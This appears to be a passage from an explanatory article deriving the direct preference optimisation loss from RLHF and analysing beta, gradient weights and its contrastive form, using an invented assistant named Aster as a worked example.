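# Direct preference optimisation as a contrastive loss: how it changes a model's identity and behaviour, and how it differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback

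## Preference pairs, reward models and reinforcement learning from human feedback

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a judge has marked one answer as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method that OpenAI had used to turn GPT-3 into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers apply both methods late in training, after a model has processed a very large body of text. By then the model can produce almost any kind of answer, and the remaining work is to settle which kind it gives, including how it replies when a user asks who it is.

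The DPO loss follows from the mathematics of RLHF in a few lines of algebra, and nearly all its quantities come from that older method.

### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until a special end token comes up. A whole answer therefore has a probability too: the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt and all earlier tokens in view. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer and $y_t$ for its token at position $t$,

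$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for the model seen as a probability distribution over answers. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy, a term now also used for language models.

Suppose a model is asked "Who are you?" and the answer is "I am Aster.", where Aster is an invented name for an assistant. If the name never appeared in its training data, the model might give "I" a probability of 0.6, "am" 0.9, "Aster" 0.001, the full stop 0.5 and the end token 0.8. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these, 0.000216, or about one in 4,600.

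These products shrink quickly. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, as Lambert (2025) does from the definitions onward in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the example, these are −0.51, −0.11, −6.91, −0.69 and −0.22, which add up to −8.44. The name contributes −6.91 of that total, so renaming the assistant, at least in this sentence, would mostly require raising the probability of that one token.

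Longer answers tend to have lower log-probabilities because each extra token adds a negative term. The difference between two models' log-probabilities for the same answer measures how much more likely one model is to give it than the other.

### Supervised fine-tuning

The most direct way to change a model's answers is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's weights to raise the log-probability of each answer. For one example the loss, the number that training pushes down, is

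$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum usually covers only the assistant's tokens. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* that developers mask the user's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to generate responses rather than user messages.

SFT works well, and for many specialised models it is the only fine-tuning used. But its data contain only answers to imitate, and its loss has no term for any particular bad answer. Probabilities must sum to one, so raising the probability of "Aster" after "I am" lowers the probability of rival tokens at that point. However, a model fine-tuned on "I am Aster" could still reply "My developers call me" followed by its old name, because no training example covers that sentence. Lambert similarly explains that SFT updates the model token by token towards a given text, while a contrastive method, which compares two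 texts, also provides information about what to avoid.

Imitation has a further drawback when the source text is of mixed quality. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which needs to recognise common programming mistakes to correct them, but should write code that resembles the rare good code in its training data, not the average. They also point out that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer.

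### Preference pairs

A preference pair has one prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. For the invented assistant, the prompt could be "Who are you?", the chosen answer "I am Aster, a research assistant", and the rejected answer "I am a large language model, and I can help with many tasks". Papers often write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, after "win" and "lose".

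The label records which answer was preferred, but not why or by how much. It is also noisy. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the project that set the pattern for RLHF, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons, so on roughly one pair in four, a different labeller would have swapped chosen and rejected.

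Most recent DPO datasets use preferences from a strong language model rather than from human labellers, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6*. The mathematics is the same in either case.

### The reward model

Ouyang and colleagues trained their InstructGPT models in three steps that became the standard recipe for RLHF. First, they used SFT to train GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstration answers. They then fitted a reward model to labellers' rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the SFT model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

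A reward model is a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the last layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a score. Labellers only choose between two answers and don't score them, so training the reward model requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices.

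That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and takes the chance that one item beats another to be its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is $e^{r}$, then for two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

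The middle step divides the numerator and denominator by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance.

Fitting the reward model means making the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The loss for one pair is

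$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer scores three points higher, and 3.05 when the rejected answer scores three points higher. Most of the training therefore comes from pairs in which the rejected answer scores higher.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predicted preferences, so the data don't determine which score counts as zero. Ouyang and colleagues chose the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. The derivation of the DPO loss depends on the fact that adding a constant leaves the preferences unchanged.

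The assumption that each answer has a single score cannot represent a labeller who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". It worked fairly well for InstructGPT, where reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on 72% of the time, and those of labellers left out of training 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which left little room for more accurate predictions.

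### Reinforcement learning on the reward model

The last step trains the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights that training can change. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. A second copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

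The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers to prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. Without it, the best policy would be the reference model, so training would change nothing.

The other term subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) is the average, over answers drawn from the policy, of the gap between the two models' log-probabilities:

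$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model is zero when their distributions over answers match and positive otherwise. It grows large when the policy often gives answers that the reference model would almost never give.

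The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises a policy for moving away from the reference model. Suppose that there are only two possible answers to "Who are you?", that the reference model gives the Aster answer 10% of the time, and that the reward model gives that answer a score of 2 and the other a score of 0. The table shows the value of the objective for three possible policies.

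| Chance of the Aster answer | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (same as reference) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.76 | 0.04 | 1.62 |

At β = 1, a policy that nearly always answers "Aster" scores worse than an unchanged policy, and an intermediate policy scores best of the three. At β = 0.1, the penalty has little effect and the reward largely determines the policy.

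According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty prevents the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer and from drifting into text on which the reward model is unreliable. The reward model was trained on answers from models close to the reference, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations, and a policy that maximises them may produce high-scoring answers that no labeller would choose.

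Ouyang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made their models worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. To counter this, they added a third term to the objective, the log-probability of ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data, weighted by a constant $\gamma$. This greatly reduced the declines in performance on those tests without lowering labellers' ratings.

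The RLHF objective is an average over answers that the policy itself generates by discrete random sampling. Because one cannot differentiate through the sampling, the objective cannot be optimised directly by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, as an SFT loss can. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

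In each cycle of PPO, the policy generates answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty at each token. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how much reward the answer will earn from that point. If an answer does better than the estimate, the update raises the probability of its tokens, and if it does worse, the update lowers it. PPO also clips the objective, so once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value when the policy generated the answer, moving it further in the same direction brings no gain. This limits how far one batch of noisy scores can move the policy.

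So RLHF makes bad answers less likely, which SFT cannot do directly. The policy has just produced these answers, and the reward model has scored them. In the InstructGPT project, this step used about 31,000 prompts without answers and no human labels.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which has 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. SFT alone produced part of the gain, and reinforcement learning added to it.

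### What RLHF costs to run

During the reinforcement learning step, PPO needs four networks at hand:

- the policy, whose weights are changing;
- the reference model, frozen, for the KL penalty;
- the reward model, frozen, for the scores;
- the value model, which trains alongside the policy and, for InstructGPT, started from the reward model's weights.

The two networks being trained need much more memory than their weights alone take up, because the program must also store gradients and the optimiser's running averages. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the resources needed by using a reward model of 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy. They had also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Later algorithms use fewer models. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, has no value model, and Lambert cites saving memory as one reason.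 It samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average.

Sampling also adds computation. The objective averages over the current policy's answers, so the policy has to keep generating new ones as its weights change. This is slow because a 500-token answer takes 500 runs of the model, one after another, whereas computing the log-probability of an existing 500-token answer takes a single run.

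In 2023, these requirements and the instability of the procedure made RLHF impractical for most groups outside the large companies. Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared that May, many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF, and most open models described as "aligned" had been through SFT only. Those groups could obtain preference pairs and run SFT, but they lacked a dependable way to use the pairs to improve a policy. DPO removes the separate reward model, the value model and all sampling during training, leaving the policy, its frozen reference model and a fixed set of preference pairs.

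## The DPO loss and where it comes from

RLHF finds a policy by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the weights. Its objective also has an exact one-line solution, which earlier researchers had derived but nobody could compute for a language model. That solution gives the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward for which a given policy is the best. They could then fit that reward to preference pairs, as RLHF fits a reward model, but the weights they adjusted were the policy's own.

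### Step 1: The best policy for a given reward

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward $r$. To keep the formulas short, let $\pi(y)$ stand for $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $r(y)$ for $r(x,y)$. Both terms of the RLHF objective are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into one:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can then move inside the other logarithm:

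$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. However, the values of that expression don't generally sum to one over all answers, so it isn't a probability distribution. Dividing by their sum fixes this. The sum has a name from physics, the partition function:

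$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now a true KL divergence, from the policy to the rescaled expression, minus $\log Z(x)$. The policy doesn't appear in $Z(x)$, so only the divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

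Lambert reads the formula as reweighting the reference model by reward, with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. In the earlier case of two possible answers, the reference model gives the Aster answer 10% of the time, and the rewards are 2 for that answer and 0 for the other. At β = 1 the multipliers are 7.39 and 1, so the weights are 0.739 and 0.9. Dividing by their sum, $Z$ = 1.639, shows that the best policy gives the Aster answer 45% of the time. At β = 0.1 the multiplier for that answer is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, and the best policy almost never gives the other one.

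With two answers, computing $Z(x)$ takes one addition. For a language model, the sum runs over every text the model could produce. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ answers of exactly 20 tokens, and each would need a probability from the reference model and a score from the reward model. Sampling could give an estimate, but often a bad one, because at β = 0.1 each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 22,000. A few rare, high-scoring answers can therefore make up most of the sum, and a sample will usually miss them.

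### Step 2: The reward for which a policy is best

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the two-answer case at β = 1, the probability of the Aster answer rose from 10% to 45.1%, a log-ratio of 1.506, and that of the other answer fell from 90% to 54.9%, a log-ratio of −0.494. Adding $\log Z$, which is 0.494, to each log-ratio recovers the rewards of 2 and 0.

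The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that have become more likely than they were under the reference model and negative for those that have become less likely. Computing it takes one run of each model on the finished answer. The second term is still impractical to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

### Step 3: Substitution into the Bradley-Terry model

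The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers in a preference pair respond to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

If labellers had given each answer a mark out of ten, matching the reward to the mark would have required $Z(x)$. Comparing answers to two different prompts would also have required it, since each prompt has its own partition function. Rankings of several answers to one prompt do not require $Z(x)$, and Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the loss for them.

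Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit reward, despite having lost a term, can express every preference that an ordinary reward model can. Two rewards that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt predict the same preferences and have the same best policy. Each group of rewards that differ only in this way contains exactly one that is the implicit reward of some policy. The proof requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero. Whether a policy trained in practice matches the one RLHF would find depends on further assumptions about the data and the training.

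### Step 4: The loss

The formula for $p(y_w \succ y_l)$ contains the best policy $\pi^*$, which nobody has. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts the weights to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For one preference pair, with every probability still conditional on the prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

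This is the reward model's loss with implicit rewards in place of the scores. Training lowers its average over all the pairs in the dataset.

### Reading the loss term by term

The first log-ratio is the chosen answer's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model. A value of 0 means training has left the answer as likely as before, and a value of 1 means training has made it about 2.7 times as likely. The second log-ratio is the same quantity for the rejected answer.

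Subtracting the second from the first gives the log-difference, written $\Delta$ below. It measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two answers. $\Delta$ rises by 3 whether the chosen answer's log-probability goes up by 3 or the rejected answer's goes down by 3.

Multiplying $\Delta$ by β gives the margin. As in the reward model's loss, the logistic function σ (the sigmoid) turns the margin into the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the chosen answer, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that chance.

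The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios start at 0 and every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.693, even if the model already strongly favoured the chosen answer. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that DPO raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the odds under the reference model, whatever those were. The loss has no separate KL penalty, so only the reference log-probabilities in the two ratios tie the policy to its starting point.

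The reference model's log-probabilities never change, because the model and the pairs are fixed. A developer can compute them once before training and then unload the reference model. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use. As in RLHF, the reference is usually the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue data, so they made one by fine-tuning a model on the chosen answers.

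### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1, the prompt is "Who are you?", the chosen answer introduces the assistant as Aster, and the rejected answer is the model's usual answer.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −12 | −2 |
| Log-probability under the policy after training | −4 | −6 |
| Log-ratio | 8 | −4 |
| Implicit reward (0.1 × log-ratio) | 0.8 | −0.4 |

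The margin is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. The sigmoid of 1.2 is 0.769, and its negative logarithm is 0.263, so the loss on this pair has fallen from 0.693 to 0.263.

The model's behaviour changes much more than you would guess from those numbers. Before training, the rejected answer was about 22,000 times as likely as the chosen one. After training, the chosen answer is about seven times as likely, so the odds have shifted by a factor of $e^{12}$, or about 163,000.

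If training had stopped halfway, with log-probabilities of −8 for the chosen answer and −4 for the rejected one, the margin would have been 0.6 and the loss 0.437. The chosen answer would have had the higher implicit reward, but the model would still have been about 55 times as likely to give the rejected one. This is common in practice. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at β = 0.1 in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. After training, the chosen answer had the higher implicit reward in 71.8% of validation pairs but was the more probable answer in only 49.5%, up from 43.5% before training. A developer who watches only the implicit rewards could conclude that an assistant has learned its new name when it still introduces itself by the old one.

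### What beta does

Descriptions of β seem to contradict one another. Teaching material on DPO often describes a higher β as making the log-difference matter more. In the derivation, β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a higher β should keep the policy closer to it. The documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a program for running DPO, contains both descriptions: β "controls the strength of the preference signal", and "Higher β means less deviation from the reference model".

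Both are correct, because the margin is β times the log-difference. With a larger β, the same log-difference gives a larger margin, and the policy needs a smaller log-difference to reach any given margin. The table shows both effects for the pair in the worked example.

| β | Loss at a log-difference of 12 | Log-difference needed for a loss of 0.263 | Shift in the odds this requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
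| 0.01 | 0.635 | 120 | about 10⁵² times |
| 0.1 | 0.263 | 12 | 163,000 times |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 2.4 | 11 times |
| 1 | 0.000006 | 1.2 | 3.3 times |

When labellers disagree, β sets how far the policy must shift the odds to minimise the loss. Suppose that 77 out of 100 labellers prefer the Aster answer and 23 prefer the other. The average loss over their 100 labels is lowest when the predicted probability is also 77%, which corresponds to a margin of about 1.2. Reaching that margin requires shifting the odds about 163,000-fold at β = 0.1, but only 3.3-fold at β = 1. Any further movement raises the loss. If all 100 labellers agreed, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew, whatever the value of β.

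*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) gives a more general derivation in which β also depends on how much labellers disagree. There, β is the coefficient on the KL penalty divided by the amount of noise in the labellers' choices, which the standard derivation sets to one. A high β can therefore reflect either a strong KL penalty or consistent labellers, and we can't tell which from preference data alone.

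*SP²DPO* (2026), which sets β separately for each pair, makes a stronger claim. It describes larger values of β as "enforcing stronger updates" and smaller ones as anchoring the policy more tightly to the reference model. The derivation implies the reverse about anchoring for the best policy. But the anchoring claim can be true of a training run that stops early, because β also scales the size of each update. At the start of training, the slope of the loss with respect to the log-difference has size β/2, so under plain gradient descent a β ten times smaller makes the first step ten times smaller.

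Kruzhilov measured the result by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at several values of β with the same learning rate. KL divergence from the reference model peaked at 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 and fell to 0.54 at β = 0.01, consistent with the derivation. At the smallest values, the policy hardly moved because the updates were too weak. Raising the learning rate can partly make up for this, and the adaptive optimisers that most developers use hide some of the effect. The turning point was far below the usual setting of 0.1, so in ordinary use a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

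Because the loss depends only on the product of β and the log-difference, it can't be used to choose β. Kruzhilov compares two runs, one at β = 0.01 and the other at β = 0.02 with half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference model differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points.

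Practitioners therefore have to choose β by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarisation, and 0.1 is still the default in Hugging Face's software. Lower values often do better, but very low ones do worse. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, the Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 score was 7.6 before DPO, 14.0 after training at β = 0.1 and 16.3 at β = 0.01, but only 12.4 at β = 0.005. A second model, Tulu 2, did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. *GAW-PO* (2026) also found that standard DPO did best near 0.02, averaged over 11 benchmarks, and that its results declined rapidly below that value.

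## What one training step does to the chosen and the rejected answer

Training lowers the DPO loss by gradient descent, so the effect of one step follows from the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each of the policy's parameters. With $m$ for the margin, the loss on one pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$. The chain rule splits its gradient into the slope of the loss with respect to the margin, which is $-\sigma(-m)$, and the slope of the margin with respect to the parameters. The reference model's log-probabilities are constants, so they drop out of the second factor, leaving

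$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, which cancels the leading minus sign. Each step therefore pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. Both pushes are scaled by β and by a weight, $\sigma(-m)$, which is the probability under the implicit rewards that a labeller would prefer the rejected answer.

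| Margin | Predicted chance that a labeller prefers the chosen answer | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −2.2 | 10% | 0.90 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 0.23 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.10 |

Every pair starts with a weight of one half, and the weight falls steadily as the margin grows, as a short derivation in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) confirms. Pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly get the largest weights. (The appendix of the original DPO paper prints the weight with the two rewards swapped, which would favour the pairs already ranked correctly. The formula in its main text is the right one.)

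The weight can shrink well before the model's answers change. Halfway through the earlier worked example, it had dropped to 0.35, but the model still gave the rejected answer a much higher probability than the chosen one.

### The step at a single token

The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so each push on an answer is a sum of pushes on single tokens. Where both answers begin with the same words, these pushes are equal and opposite, so they cancel. If the chosen answer is "I am Aster" and the rejected one is "I am a large language model", the words "I am" contribute nothing to the step. The answers first differ at the next token, which is "Aster" in one and "a" in the other.

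At each position in an answer, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A gradient step that raises the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ pushes that token's logit up in proportion to $1-p$, and pushes every other logit down in proportion to that other token's probability. A step that lowers the log-probability does the reverse.

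Suppose "Aster" has a probability of 0.1% and "a" has 90%, with the remaining 9.9% spread thinly over thousands of tokens. The table shows what one very large step would do if training could change the logits directly. It leaves out β and the weight.

| | "Aster" | "a" | All other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the step | 0.10% | 90.0% | 9.9% |
| Push "Aster" up only | 0.58% | 78.2% | 21.2% |
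| Push "a" down only | 0.11% | 89.1% | 10.8% |
| Both pushes, as in DPO | 0.63% | 76.5% | 22.9% |

Here the upward push causes most of the change, because it also lowers the logit of "a", the most likely competing token. The downward push on "a" has a strength of only 0.1 because "a" is so likely. When the rejected token is rare, the downward push accounts for more of the change. At a probability of 1%, its strength is 0.99. In all three cases, nearly all the probability that "a" loses goes to tokens that appear in neither answer.

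A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a step on one pair also changes other answers. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) measured this by taking one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The likelihood of unrelated answers barely changed, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they took one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the chosen answers became less likely, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

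Kim and colleagues also prove that a training step makes an answer more likely if it wins more of its comparisons in the data than the implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins fewer. At the start of training, a chosen answer that appears in one pair has won 100% of its comparisons against a prediction of 50%, so it should become more likely. This rule treats each answer's probability as if it could change independently. They attribute the result for the whole batch partly to spillover between similar answers.

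### Training without the weight

Rafailov and colleagues tested a baseline without DPO's weighting. It maximises the log-probability of the chosen answer and minimises that of the rejected one, with an optional coefficient between 0 and 1 on the second part. They compared it with DPO in an experiment on writing positive film reviews, where DPO earned more reward at every level of KL divergence. They left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because most of its output was meaningless. For a Reddit post about a relationship, the model's summary was the word "girl" followed by "when", repeated over and over. Another summary began with a few words about an old woman tripping, then became repetitive too.

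"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" attributes the unlikelihood baseline's meaningless responses to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. A log-probability has no lower limit, so the baseline can always improve its objective by making a rejected answer even less likely. The downward push on a token approaches full strength as the token's probability approaches zero, so nothing in the baseline slows the process. DPO slows it with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows. At a margin of 6, the weight is 0.0025, about a two-hundredth of its starting value.

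The weight is also the only part of the gradient that contains the reference model, so without it the update doesn't depend on the policy's starting point. For summarisation, the published evidence is only two sample outputs with no win rate, but the algebra gives good reason to expect this kind of failure.

### Each push on its own

SFT on the chosen answers applies only the upward push, scaled by a constant instead of β times the weight. When Rafailov and colleagues tested this as a baseline on the Reddit summaries, it did not significantly improve on the SFT model they started from, whereas GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time. One likely reason is that the chosen summaries came from a similarly trained SFT model, so imitating them mostly taught the policy to write summaries it could already write, while the comparison with the rejected summaries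 provided new information.

Rafailov and colleagues call their unweighted baseline "unlikelihood", after a method with a safer formula. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues set out to stop language models from repeating themselves. They selected unwanted tokens, such as words that had already appeared in the text, and added this term to the usual SFT loss for each unwanted token $c$:

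$$-\log\big(1 - \pi(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

This term cannot fall below zero, and it pushes the token's logit down with strength $p$ instead of $1-p$. A token with a probability of 0.1% receives a push of 0.001, compared with 0.999 under the unweighted baseline. Welleck and colleagues found that their method made text less repetitive, whereas the baseline of the same name had the opposite effect. DPO lies between the two, because its downward push doesn't fade as a rejected token becomes rare but does fade as the margin of the whole pair grows.

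Training only on rejected answers can also work with a weight like DPO's. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a method for making models forget private or harmful material, trains this way and pushes down less on answers that have already become much less likely than under the reference model. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues examined NPO and then used the same analysis to separate the effects of the two pushes in DPO. They collected answers from the fully trained model and calculated, at each earlier checkpoint, whether the upward push alone would make those answers more or less likely. They did the same for the downward push.

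With NPO, the downward push moved the model steadily towards its final answers, even though the data contained no answers to imitate. With DPO, the effect of each push depended on the prompts. On new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, the upward push moved a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model towards its final answers, and the downward push had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from a different dataset, the upward push at first moved the model towards its final answers while the downward push moved it away, but later in training this reversed. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a similar change. SFT on the chosen answers would therefore miss part of what DPO does on unfamiliar prompts, although Wang and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show whether the downward push improves the model's answers to them.

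### In what sense the loss is contrastive

A contrastive loss trains a model to score one item, the positive, above one or more others, the negatives. The idea goes back to the 1990s, and *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) traces its development from losses on pairs of items to losses with many negatives. The usual modern form is InfoNCE, which *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced for learning from unlabelled speech, images and text. The model has to pick the positive out of a set, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the right choice. For a positive with score $s_0$ and $K$ negatives with scores $s_1$ to $s_K$, the formula, as in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), is

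$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{\sum_{i=0}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}$$

The fraction is a softmax over the scores, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply it separates them. In image training, the positive might be a second crop of the same photograph, and the negatives might be crops of other photographs.

With one negative, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{s_0/\tau}$ gives

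$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_0 - s_1)/\tau}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{s_0 - s_1}{\tau}\right)$$

*Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning* (2024) likewise treats InfoNCE as the extension of a loss with one negative. If the score is the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability of an answer, and $\tau$ is $1/\beta$, this is exactly the DPO loss. The chosen answer is the positive and the rejected answer is the only negative. (GRPO, which compares answers within a group, has a contrastive reading too.)

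Image models typically score pairs by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and always lies between −1 and 1. DPO instead compares the probabilities of whole texts using log-ratios, which can fall without limit.

Another difference is that InfoNCE usually draws its negatives at random from other data, while a DPO negative is a particular answer to the same prompt. The choice of negatives affects what a model learns, because it only has to learn whatever separates the positive from the negatives. In the speech experiments of *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, a simple classifier identified speech sounds from the model's representations with 64.6% accuracy when the negatives came from other recordings of the same speaker. Accuracy fell to 57.3% when they came from recordings of a mixture of speakers, presumably because the model could rule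 out many negatives by voice alone.

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) relates DPO to another contrastive loss, the margin ranking loss, which is zero once the positive's score exceeds the negative's by at least a target amount. DPO is a smooth version of this loss. Its scores are the policy's log-probabilities, and its target is the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected answer's under the reference model. In the worked example, the reference model gave the chosen answer a log-probability of −12 and the rejected answer −2, so the target is −10. A policy can meet this target while still strongly favouring the rejected answer.

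### Only the gap is constrained

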